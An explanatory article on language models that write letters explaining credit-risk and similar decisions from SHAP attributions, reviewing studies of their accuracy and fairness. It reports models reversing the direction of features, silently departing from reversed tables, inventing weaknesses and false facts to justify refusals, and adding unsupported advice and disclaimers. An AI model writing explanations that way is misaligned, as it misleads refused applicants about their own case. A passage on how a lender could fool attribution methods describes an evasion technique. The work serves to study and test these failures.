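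With three features and a probability, each text has about ten entries, so six errors are roughly 0.6% of all entries. This hardly matters when the writing model makes many mistakes, but the most faithful model in the study got only 1.4% of directions wrong, so a few misreadings could noticeably change its result. The researchers confirmed that extraction errors did not cause the significant differences they reported between social groups. They could not rule out that undetected errors had hidden other differences.

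### Scores for prompts, models and people

The detailed prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed produced texts that were much more accurate on rank and sign than those from the brief prompt, but only slightly more accurate on values. The texts stated 96 to 99% of values correctly with the detailed prompt and 94 to 97% with the brief one, probably because copying a number from a table is easy.

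The 60 handwritten explanations also served as a human comparison, since their writers had followed the same detailed instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct entries. The researchers repeated the whole experiment four times because the output of language models varies even at their most predictable setting. The ranges show the lowest and highest results.

| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
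|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5 | 98.3–98.7 | 96.2–98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8 | 98.3–98.8 | 98.2–98.4 |
| Mistral Large | 83.8–86.7 | 98.3–99.6 | 98.1–98.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0–82.9 | 96.2 | 99.4–100 |
| Researchers | 93.6–96.6 | 97.1–97.5 | 93.3–95.4 |

The people conveyed the order of importance better than three of the four language models. They did about as well on direction and slightly worse on values. They may have lost some points by rounding, because the researchers had asked them to avoid long decimals.

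These percentages are calculated per feature, but an applicant receives a whole letter. Sixty letters covering four features each contain 240 statements about whether a feature helped or hurt. A sign accuracy of 98.3% means that four of these statements are wrong, and if they fall in different letters, one applicant in 15 receives a false statement. Llama's rank accuracy of 82% corresponds to about 43 misplaced features. If most of these come from two features trading places, about a third of its letters could contain such a swap.

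All four language models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models in October 2026, some of them small and cheap, and found sign accuracy ranging from 71% to 99%.

### Similarity scores, LLM judges and human raters

An older way to evaluate a generated explanation is to measure how closely it resembles one that a person wrote about the same case. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors, and it is 1 when both point in the same direction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared each of their 60 human-written texts with 60 by GPT-4o. For 42 of the human-written texts, the most similar GPT-4o text was the one about the same prediction. With BLEURT, an older similarity measure,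 this was true for 29.

The method detects a text's topic well but its errors poorly. When the researchers gave the language models reversed attributions, the average similarity to the human texts fell by at most 0.011, from about 0.93. Reversing an attribution can change as little as one word, as in "raised your risk" and "lowered your risk". *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) gives more extreme examples from medicine. A garbled text about a chat session and a software lesson scored 0.88 against a doctor's note on pain relief for broken ribs, and an empty text scored 0.31 against a sentence about morphine. The study concerns language models that explain their own medical answers, but the fault lies in the similarity score and would affect loan letters too. A bank would also need a human-written text for every new applicant, which would make the language model unnecessary.

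An LLM judge is a language model that rates texts in place of a human rater. It needs no reference text, and it can rate qualities that the extraction method does not measure, such as clarity. To rate accuracy, the judge is usually given both the text and the attribution and produces an overall score, whereas the extractor is given only the text.

Such judges can miss important errors. Early versions of the Grader in Explingo regularly missed a wrong direction when the feature's value was right. They could easily have accepted "having no checking account raised your risk" when having no account had lowered it. They also marked accurate texts as inaccurate for leaving out some values. Zytek and colleagues therefore added explicit instructions on both points. The Grader marked each text five times, and at least four of the five marks always agreed. This shows that the Grader was consistent,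 but not that its marks were correct.

The scores can also look more precise than they are. Lukassen and colleagues used G-Eval, which weights each possible mark by the probability the judge assigns to it, so a judge that puts 70% on a mark of 4 and 30% on a mark of 5 gives 4.3. But they report that G-Eval's correlation with human judgments is only 0.51, where 1 would mean that the judge ranks texts in the same order as people do. Besides favouring their own output, LLM judges tend to prefer longer texts and texts in certain positions on a list. Lukassen and colleagues limited every explanation to 200 words to reduce the effect of length. In a later paper, they cite earlier research in which LLM judges reached the same broad conclusions as people but were weaker at verifying numbers.

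Human and LLM raters do not always agree, even in their broad conclusions. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compares ratings of the same explanations by people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The language models' ratings of satisfaction, completeness and usefulness differed significantly from the human ratings. This alone does not show whose ratings were better, but it means that a high rating from an LLM does not establish that readers are satisfied.

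Some researchers combine a judge with blind reading. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026), a program checks the structured claims that accompany each text, but not the prose itself. The researchers therefore added a judge, Claude Opus 5, from a different model family than the models that wrote the texts. For 400 cases, the judge first read only the text and classified a feature's importance over six months as rising, falling, unchanged or unclear from the text. The researchers then scored these answers against the recorded trends. This part of the test works much like extraction, and it catches claims that are correct in the structured form but garbled in the prose, which the program misses.

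Human raters can notice misleading emphasis or an unfortunate phrase that the scoring rules don't cover, but they are slow. Experts also make mistakes; seven of the 60 explanations the researchers wrote themselves turned out to be wrong or unclear. Lay readers cannot judge accuracy unless they see the attribution and understand it. According to Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, existing user surveys had measured people's preferences, but not whether the texts were faithful.

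### Whether the attribution matches the model

All the accuracy checks described so far assume that the attribution is correct, as both Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues and He and Martens state. If the SHAP values misdescribe the credit model, an explanation can score 100% on rank, sign and value and still give the applicant a false account of her score.

Correlated features can make a text misleading even when it matches the attribution. Suppose a model uses only the length of the loan and gives every 48-month loan a risk of 0.30, compared with an average of 0.20. Suppose also that everyone who borrows as much as this applicant does so over 48 months. To calculate SHAP values, the software needs the average score when only the loan amount is known. It can average over real applicants who borrowed that amount, which gives 0.30 because they all have 48-month loans. SHAP then gives +0.05 to the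 length and +0.05 to the amount, even though the model never uses the amount. An explanation could correctly report that the amount added five percentage points, but if the applicant asked for less money over the same 48 months, her score would not change.

The software can instead combine her loan amount with loan lengths taken from all applicants. The amount then gets zero and the length gets the full +0.10, which describes this model better. But the software now has to score people who do not exist, such as someone who borrows a very large sum for six months. A more complicated model's scores for such people may be meaningless, because it was not trained on anyone like them.

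The result also depends on the baseline, the group whose average score serves as the starting point. Suppose the model is linear and each extra month adds a third of a percentage point to the risk. Compared with all applicants, whose loans average 21 months, a 48-month loan adds nine points. Compared only with people who are renovating a house, whose loans average 60 months, the same loan lowers the risk by four points. Both figures are correct, but the applicant would read in one letter that the length of her loan counted against her and in the other that it helped. A reader who doesn't know the comparison group cannot make sense of either statement.

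Different attribution methods can also produce different lists for the same score, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took the idea for their rank and sign measures from work on this problem. A text that matches a SHAP list perfectly may not match a LIME list, and its accuracy score cannot show which list describes the model better. LLM judges' ratings don't show this either, as Lukassen and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of texts based on SHAP and those based on LIME.

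A dishonest lender could use this freedom to choose the method or baseline that ranks an embarrassing feature lower. It could also exploit the artificial applicants that some versions of SHAP rely on, by using a model that detects unlikely combinations of features and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring real people by a discriminatory one. The attribution would then largely describe the harmless rule, and text that accurately reported the attribution would mislead the person who had been discriminated against.

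Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, whom Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite, argue that even exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction. For example, a rule might refuse everyone who has a recent default or an unpaid tax bill. If half of all applicants have a default and, independently, half have a tax bill, the rule refuses 75% of them. An applicant with a default and no tax bill has a 100% chance of refusal. SHAP divides the difference of 0.25 between her chance and the average into +0.375 for the default and −0.125 for the absence of a tax bill. A letter could faithfully tell her that having no tax bill worked in her favour, but the rule would have refused her with or without one.

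A defender of SHAP can reply that it has a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the features. For somebody who did not yet know about the default, learning that she had no tax bill would have lowered the chance of refusal from 75% to 50%. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof strengthens this defence, but it applies only after someone has decided how to fill in missing features and which group to use as the baseline. The problems with correlated features and baselines come from those decisions, which neither the proof nor TreeSHAP's exact calculation settles.

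Another approach is to test the text directly against the model. If an explanation says the length of the loan counted most against the applicant, her predicted risk should fall when someone changes 48 months to 24 and runs the model again. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test for models that play Crafter, a survival game. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in a slightly altered situation. The researchers ran the player in those situations and counted how many predictions came true.

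Explanations from a language model without explanation tools scored 0.14 out of 1. Explanations from systems that could use SHAP and other tools, but did not have to verify their drafts, scored 0.17 and 0.18. An LLM judge gave the same texts 0.97 or more for relevance and fluency. The texts explained a game-playing model, which is much harder to describe than a credit model, so explanations of loan decisions would probably score higher.

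Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of models trained on German Credit, a diabetes dataset and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. They scored each explanation only on whether it correctly predicted if a change in the input would raise or lower the model's predicted probability, so guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than any system with tools. The researchers think it relied on general knowledge that happened to match these models. To test this, they removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. On COMPAS, the score of the language model without tools then fell from 0.78 to 0.54, although the effect varied between datasets. Predicting the direction of a change is also easier than naming a model's main features, which the language models in the LendingClub study did badly.

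Testing an explanation in this way requires access to the model. A bank has that access, but a refused applicant normally does not.

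## Explanations that contradict the model

A sign error is a statement that a feature raised the risk when the feature actually lowered it, or the reverse. It can do more damage than a wrong number. The invented loan applicant has no checking account, which lowered her predicted risk by four percentage points. If her letter says the missing account counted against her, she may well open one before she applies again, and her predicted risk will then probably go up.

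Some sign errors are random, but many involve features whose effect contradicts common sense or occur in explanations of refusals. Researchers attribute these errors to associations the language model learned in training and to its tendency to justify whatever decision the prompt contains.

### Why a language model reverses a sign

A language model writes one likely word at a time, based on the prompt and the patterns in its training text. In ordinary writing about loans, the words "no checking account" are followed by talk of risk far more often than praise. The only contrary evidence in the prompt is the minus sign in front of 0.04. Many prompts also ask why each feature had its effect, and it is hard to explain why lacking a checking account would make someone a safer borrower. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that having to explain an unreasonable-looking table makes a language model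 more likely to depart from it. They did not test this by leaving out the request for reasons.

Conflicts between a prompt and a model's training predate these explanations. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answers in short passages with wrong ones, then asked language models questions about the passages. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Later researchers found that models follow a conflicting document when it is the only one they receive, but resist it if they have first received evidence against it. A loan prompt arguably contains such evidence, since the refusal suggests that the applicant's features are bad.

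The error also occurs with genuine attributions. He and Martens describe a pupil whose lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote that it lowered the chance. A second language model, meant to improve only the flow of the texts, sometimes recommended the same kind of change to make a feature's effect fit common sense. Prior expectations do not explain all the errors, however. Of the 100 initial texts, 31 contained an error of order, direction or value, and the largest group of these had no identifiable cause.

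A feature's name alone may influence how a language model describes the feature's effect. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares the direction that language models give for each feature's effect with SHAP values calculated for their own predictions on financial data. Gemma-2-9B got the direction right 50% of the time, and 57% when it also had to give reasons. The paper attributes such errors to "lexical priors in feature names". These models were explaining their own predictions rather than another model's risk scores, but the feature names are the same in both tasks.

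The second cause is the decision itself. A letter of refusal has to give reasons for refusing, and a favourable feature interrupts those reasons. The sentence "Having no checking account lowered your risk" needs a "however" before it and another after it, so it is easier to continue the list of problems. Both this and common sense push the text towards describing the missing checking account as a risk, so a single wrong letter cannot show which of the two was responsible.

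*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The paper's risk model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan raised the estimate by far the most (+0.33), while the applicant's income (−0.06), age (−0.01) and purpose for borrowing (−0.07) all lowered it. A small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, used to explain the result, wrote that all three of these raised the risk and did not mention the size of the loan. It always picked the most likely next word, so running it again would have produced the same text.

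Pratama and Tseng conclude that the language model's prior knowledge overrode the evidence. This could explain how the text treated the business venture, which sounds risky, but not how it treated the income. Most people would expect an income of $92,000 to help an applicant, and the attribution showed that it did. The text still presented it as a point against the applicant, which looks more like an attempt to justify the score of 94%. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case can't show how often this happens, and current models are far more capable than the one they used.

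Their data also show why even sound general knowledge is a poor substitute for the attribution. They calculated attributions for 100 applicants and counted how often each feature pushed the score in its most common direction. Income did so for only 53% of applicants, so a language model that always described its effect in the same way would be wrong for at least 47%. The loan as a share of income was more consistent, at 79%, but a fixed rule would still be wrong for at least 21%.

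### Reversing the table on purpose

To see what language models do with an implausible attribution, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues made some. They took 60 attribution tables about football awards, school results and German loans, switched every sign and reversed the order of importance. The sizes of the contributions stayed where they were. For the loan applicant, the change would look like this:

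| Position | Original table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan length, 48 months: +0.09 | No checking account: +0.09 |
| 2 | Low savings: +0.06 | Low savings: −0.06 |
| 3 | No checking account: −0.04 | Loan length, 48 months: −0.04 |

A language model that followed the reversed table would tell her that her low savings had helped. Researchers had four models from 2024 write explanations from such tables, then compared the direction given for each factor with the original table. If a model had followed the reversed table exactly, none of its directions would have matched the original. Ordinary errors would have raised the share of matches to about 4% at most, because the models got 1 to 4% of directions wrong when the tables were genuine.

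The actual figures were much higher. Mistral Large restored 15 to 18% of the signs to their original direction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 24 to 27%, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B about 30%. Each model made 240 statements about direction per run, so Llama changed more than 70 of them back, while slips alone would account for about 10. The effect was stronger on the German loans, where the models restored between 21% and 40% of the signs, although they had made errors in fewer than 2% of cases with the genuine loan tables.

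The rest of each text mostly followed the reversed table. The models still copied about 98% of the feature values correctly and nearly always kept the false order of importance. They departed from the table mainly where it contradicted common sense. Low savings are obviously bad, but there is rarely an obvious answer to whether savings should matter more than the length of a loan.

The details of the school data also support this. The sign that models restored most often was the one for the number of classes a pupil had previously failed, and it is hard to explain why more failures would help somebody pass. The researchers caution that nearly every restored sign was intuitive largely because the original signs were mostly intuitive. How often the models restored signs, and for which features, still needs explaining.

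These percentages are not error rates for real letters. A genuine attribution may contain one surprising sign, but here every sign was wrong, including a claim that scoring five goals made a football award less likely. The restored statements were also true of the risk model, since the original table was correct. The extractor may also have inflated the count by interpreting some vague sentences in the intuitive direction.

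The models silently changed some signs and left most as they were, which could make a corrupted table harder to catch. Suppose a bank's software accidentally supplied the contributions to the chance of repayment instead of default. Every sign would be reversed, and staff would soon notice letters that praised applicants for their low savings. If the language model silently corrected a third of the statements, the letters would look more sensible and the fault could go unnoticed for longer.

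The true sign of a feature like the missing checking account is surprising, so reversing it in the table produces the expected sign, which the language model has no reason to correct. Measuring how often models get such features wrong requires real attributions.

### Five language models and 400 refusals

In late October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues selected 400 people whose predicted risk had led to an unfavourable decision, 100 from each of their four datasets: German loan applicants, employees of Saudi companies, pupils at two Portuguese schools, and American law school applicants. They then had five language models explain each decision to the person concerned in at most 250 words.

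The prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, the person's full profile, and comparison figures for people who received the favourable decision. The language model had to label each of the three features as pushing toward or away from the bad outcome.

The researchers ran every case under three conditions. In the first, the profile included the person's protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, which the law restricts as grounds for treating people differently. In the second, they removed these attributes. In the third, they gave one attribute a false value, such as listing a woman as a man, and left the rest of the profile unchanged. The risk models had never used the protected attributes, and the researchers stated this in the prompt.

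The table shows how often the texts gave the right direction when the prompt included the protected attributes. The prices are what the providers charged in bulk per million output tokens (words or parts of words).

| Language model | Price | German loans | Saudi employees | Portuguese pupils | Law school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
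| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 93% | 98% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | $0.75 | 81% | 92% | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 68% | 72% | 72% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.30 | 61% | 64% | 71% | 89% | 71% |

All five models copied at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, so even the cheap ones could generally read the prompt. The cheap models mainly made mistakes about the direction of each feature's effect and the order of the features. On the German loans, GPT-4o mini got about two in five directions wrong. Each letter covered three features, so this is more than one false statement per applicant on average.

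In 86% of the errors, the explanation presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, misreported 51–59% of all favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A refused applicant could therefore not trust any particular item on a small model's list of problems, because the list would also include about half of her strengths.

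On the German loans, 43% of the sign errors came from three feature values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, did so 80 to 94% of the time. Their averages are high because common sense matches the attribution for many features.

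Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter to the applicant with a predicted risk of 70% says that a "critical" credit history helped the applicant, and adds that over 40% of approved borrowers have the same kind of history. A comparison like this makes a surprising statement easier to accept without an invented reason.

Prior expectations had their clearest effect among the Saudi employees, where the risk model predicted who would resign. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk for every employee in the sample who had it. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 texts, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That belief is reasonable for employees in general, but it doesn't match what the risk model had learned.

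For a third of the Portuguese pupils, the three largest contributions all pointed toward passing, so they did not explain why the school would send those pupils to remedial classes. This can happen because SHAP values are measured from the average score, not from the cut-off. Suppose the average pupil has a 16% risk of failing, and a certain pupil's features lower hers to 12%. Her largest contributions are all in her favour, but her risk is still above the school's cut-off of 10%. An accurate letter would tell her that the school gives extra help even to some pupils whose risk is below average.

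Mistral Large and Ministral 14B often described strengths like hers as weaknesses. For example, pupils who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini misstated facts about some of the Saudi employees. People who had received job offers from other companies read that they had few such offers, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. This false value was the most common one among employees who got the favourable decision. Someone who received this letter might think the company had mixed up its records.

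Error rates depend on the cases as well as on the language model. The texts that He and Martens started from gave the right direction for 98.8% of features on German loans, although an older model had written them. In the 2026 study, Mistral Large got only 81% right. The difference is probably due largely to the selection of cases, because He and Martens included equal numbers of borrowers who had repaid and who had defaulted, while Van den Bulck and colleagues used only refusals. If the prediction is good, a missing checking account that lowered the risk is consistent with it, so the language model is less likely to reverse the direction. A bank that tested its system on a mixture of approvals and refusals could find a low average error rate and still send many refused applicants a false reason.

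Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that only richer institutions may be able to afford accurate explanations. At the listed prices, however, a 250-word letter with a prompt of about 1,500 words would cost roughly half a US cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy is a more serious obstacle because the models small enough for a company to run easily on its own computers, such as Ministral 14B, made many more errors.

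### Why the same errors affect some groups more

If a language model always gets a certain feature value wrong and more women than men have that value, more women will receive a false explanation, even though the model treats everyone with that value alike. This happened with one to five years of work experience, which 53% of the women in the Saudi sample had, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. The gap between age groups was just as large, at 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones, because young people have less experience.

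There was a similar gap in how accurately the letters ranked factors. GPT-4o mini usually presented the checking account as the main factor in a loan decision, regardless of the attribution. It was actually the main factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the letters gave the right main factor for 90% of the men and 65% of the women.

Justifying the decision can have the same effect. All three main features were favourable for 44% of pupils in poor health, compared with 25% of other pupils, so their explanations more often included an invented weakness. Even without the health information in the prompt, Mistral Large gave the right direction for 83% of the features of pupils in poor health, compared with 92% for healthier pupils. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 56% and 75%.

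The researchers found 19 statistically significant group differences in accuracy, most of which disadvantaged women and young employees. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few mistakes for such gaps to appear. When the researchers inspected the texts, they found no clear cause for some of the 19 differences.

### What changes when the prompt includes sex, race or age

A language model can also respond to the protected attribute itself. The false labels in the third condition let the researchers separate this response from the effect of the other features. A difference should change with the label if the label causes it, and stay the same if the rest of the profile does. The next table applies this test to three of the differences.

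| Measure | Group with its true label | Same people with a false label | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature's direction correct (GPT-4o mini) | Employees aged 21–30: 34% | Labelled 31–40: 32% | Employees over 30: 67% |
| Text mentions race or sex (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Non-white applicants: 38% | Labelled white: 10% | White applicants: 12% |
| Tone of the text (GPT-4.1) | Girls: 0.44 | Labelled as boys: 0.36 | Boys: 0.37 |

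Labeling the young employees as older did not make their explanations more accurate, because their profiles still showed the few years of experience that triggered the error. In the other two rows, the false label almost eliminated the difference.

The mentions of race and sex in the second row come from the law school letters and are nearly all disclaimers, such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the five models, added these disclaimers to 38% of the letters to non-white applicants and 60% of those to Hispanic applicants. The prompt included only the weaker claim that the risk model had not used these attributes. Race could still have played an indirect role, since other features in a profile can be related to it.

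The disclaimers also took up space. Letters were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without one. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of these additional features when the prompt disclosed race and sex, and letters to the same people covered 28% when it withheld them. The law school data have only three additional features, so this amounts to about four fewer facts in every ten letters. The loss is modest, but it left applicants with less information about their own case and a disclaimer they could not act on. The researchers list a significant gap on this measure between the two versions of the prompt, but not between white and non-white applicants.

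For the Portuguese pupils, the label led GPT-4o mini to give false reasons for the result. It mentioned health in 28% of the texts about pupils in poor health and 2% of those about pupils in good health. In nearly half of these passages, it claimed that health affected the result, although the researchers had stated in the prompt that the risk model did not use it. When they labelled healthy pupils as unhealthy, the share of texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

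The evidence on tone is the weakest part of the study. The researchers counted the words in each text that appear on a standard list of positive and negative words, and calculated

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{pos}}-n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

where $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of positive and negative words. The score is 1 if all of them are positive and −1 if all are negative. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys (0.37) than to girls (0.44), and the difference disappeared when the prompt left out the pupil's sex. In a text with 20 such words, however, it corresponds to less than one word. The list was also made for product reviews, and it counts "risk" as negative, which a letter about credit risk can hardly avoid.

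Five other differences in tone were significant. GPT-4o mini wrote more negatively about older loan applicants when the researchers changed their age to 25, and Mistral Large wrote more negatively about younger pupils when the prompt gave their age. Both changes match common ideas about who is a risk. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's loan applications even when the applicant was labeled as a man, so that gap had a different origin, perhaps partly that more of the women had overdrawn accounts.

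### Why removing the attributes is only a partial solution

Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt reduces differences that come from the label. In the study, this cut the share of non-white law school applicants who received a disclaimer from 38% to 8%. The remaining disclaimers probably come from the general note about protected attributes, which stayed in the prompt.

Removing protected attributes from the prompt does not help when an ordinary feature value triggers the error. Years of work experience have to be in the prompt if they are among the main factors, and a language model that gets them wrong will do so whether or not the prompt includes the employee's age. For the small models, the removal sometimes had side effects. In its texts for women in the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini gave 95.6% of feature values correctly when the prompt included the protected attributes, but only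 84.2% when it did not, because it more often replaced facts about job offers with false ones. The researchers do not explain why. With Ministral 14B, removing the attributes had the opposite effect for young employees and made the directions more accurate.

Some differences between groups are fair. In the law school letters, the models mentioned undergraduate grades more often when the grades were above average, and more women than men had above-average grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned grades to 54% of the women but to 13% of the men whom the researchers had labelled as women, so it was responding to the grades and not the label. It is reasonable for a letter to point out a real strength, but a disclaimer that depends on the applicant's race is harder to defend.

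The only combination that showed no significant difference between groups was one of the two most expensive models with the protected attributes withheld. Each dataset had only 100 cases, so the study could have missed smaller differences. It also used a single prompt in English and one text per case, and did not collect applicants' reactions to the letters.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

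GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and stronger models than any of the five were available by the time of the study. The large models were so much more accurate than the small ones that the newest models may well make fewer sign errors.

Some evidence from a related task supports this. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests how well language models turn short factual statements into text when the statements are true, altered or invented. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on altered facts scored only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, which is still small. But the researchers deliberately used local knowledge about the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which language models are less likely to have learned.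 The belief that a borrower without a bank account is a bad risk is much more widespread, so it could have a stronger effect on what a model writes.

An average score would also hide the problem if it affects only a few features. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend that tests include feature values with a surprising effect, and refusals where none of the main features counts against the applicant. A bank could find such cases in its own records by searching for refused applicants whose missing checking account lowered their risk score.

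## Reasons, causes and advice that the model never supplied

An explanation can state every sign, rank and value correctly and still make claims that have no basis in the attribution. The SHAP value of +0.09 for the invented applicant's 48-month loan doesn't show why the model gives long loans a higher risk. If her letter says long loans are risky because a borrower's circumstances can change, that reason comes from the language model's general knowledge. This added reason may well be true, but the random forest learned only patterns in old repayment records, and this pattern could have another cause. Perhaps people who were already short of money asked for longer loans to keep the instalments low.

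### From a reason to a piece of advice

The claims that an explanation adds to the model's output vary in strength. A background reason is about borrowers in general, a causal claim is about this applicant, and advice covers what she should do and what will happen if she does it. The first sentence in the table is the one that the attribution supports.

| Sentence in the letter | Evidence that would support it |
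|---|---|
| The length of your loan raised your predicted risk by nine percentage points | The attribution |
| Long loans are risky because circumstances can change | Research on why borrowers default |
| The length of your loan makes you more likely to default | Evidence that borrowers like her repay more often when the loan is shorter and nothing else differs |
| The bank would approve a 24-month loan | The model's score for her application with 24 months in place of 48 |

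The letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the German Credit applicant with a 70% risk contains several such claims, although Van den Bulck and colleagues scored it as 100% faithful. It says that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion" and that this raised concerns about repayment. It then advises the applicant to request a loan closer to 18 months, consider borrowing less and build up the checking account. The researchers' prompt required the letter to explain what the person should do next, but their faithfulness measures cover only the features' values, signs and ranks and the predicted probability, so bad advice could not have lowered the score. The loan amount was not among the three features whose SHAP values the prompt listed. The language model had only the amount requested, 5,096 marks, which was nearly double the average among approved applicants.

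Some added claims describe a person's life. Martens and colleagues print a GPT-4 story about a pupil who, their model predicted, would fail mathematics. The story opens with the claim that the pupil "has been going through a challenging time" and suggests that poor health could be affecting the pupil's concentration. The data include a low health rating but don't record whether the pupil was going through a difficult period.

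Readers can also supply the cause themselves. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses a jobseeker whose age group, 56 and over, raised the predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The attribution shows only that the age group raised the score, but readers are likely to conclude that being 56 or over keeps people out of work. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods measure associations. Reading these as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

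### Why the advice does not follow from the attribution

Subtracting the loan length's contribution from the applicant's score doesn't give her score for a 24-month loan. The result, 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25, is exactly the bank's limit, and the bank would still refuse an applicant with that score. But SHAP compares 48 months with the mix of loan lengths among all applicants, so her score at any other length can't be worked out from the +0.09 alone.

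Suppose that half of all applicants want to repay over 12 months, 30% over 24, 15% over 36 and 5% over 48, which again makes an average of 21 months. Suppose also that the effect of loan length does not depend on the rest of the application. Two different models could then give this applicant the following scores:

| Loan length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 24 months | 0.26 | 0.36 |
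| 36 months | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 48 months (her application) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average over all applicants' loan lengths | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **SHAP value of the 48 months** | **+0.09** | **+0.09** |

The attribution is the same for both models, so the letter would be too. Asking for 24 months brings her close to approval if the bank uses model A, but raises her predicted risk if it uses model B. Model B might arise if the lender in the old data gave its longest loans only to customers it already trusted.

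Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up to the gap between the score and the average, and which treat features separately when the model does. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, a person who sees only the attribution may do no better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. A value of zero also doesn't mean that changing the feature would have no effect. The researchers quote a study of clinical trials that mistakenly took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results.

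The theorem describes the worst case, because it concerns whether a method works for every model of a given kind. Simple linear models are an exception. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

A better attribution method would not remove the difficulty entirely. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no method can both always point toward a change that would reverse the decision and give similar people similar explanations. For example, a model might refuse loans of around 36 months but approve shorter and longer ones. An applicant who wants 35 months needs to hear "shorter", and one who wants 37 needs to hear "longer". If the explanation changes gradually between them, someone in the middle gets no direction, even though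 a change either way would help.

To support the advice, the bank can rerun the model with the changed input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what the score or decision would have been if a particular input had been different. With model A, the letter could say, "For a 24-month loan, with everything else unchanged, your predicted risk would have been 26%, and we would still have refused." A bank can run this test for every loan length it offers at almost no cost. The explanation also fits the EU Court of Justice's requirement that people be able to see how far different data would have changed the outcome.

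However, shortening a loan "with everything else unchanged" can be unrealistic. The applicant whom Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised to aim for 18 months wanted to borrow 5,096 marks. Shortening the loan from 48 months to 18 would raise the monthly instalment from about 106 marks to about 283, before interest. German Credit also records instalments as a share of the borrower's income, so a realistic test would have to change that figure too. The higher instalments might cancel some of the benefit of the shorter loan.

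### Changing the score and changing the risk

Even a correct counterfactual explanation is about the model's score, not the applicant's chance of repaying. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, where a person's response to a model makes the real outcome better, from gaming, where it changes only the prediction. In the German Credit model, having no checking account lowers the predicted risk. An applicant with a nearly empty account might therefore get a better score by closing it, with no change in income or debts. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

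A shorter loan is harder to classify. It leaves less time for something to go wrong, but the higher instalments could push a borrower into default. Rerunning the model can't settle which effect is stronger, because the model learned from borrowers who chose their loans for their own reasons.

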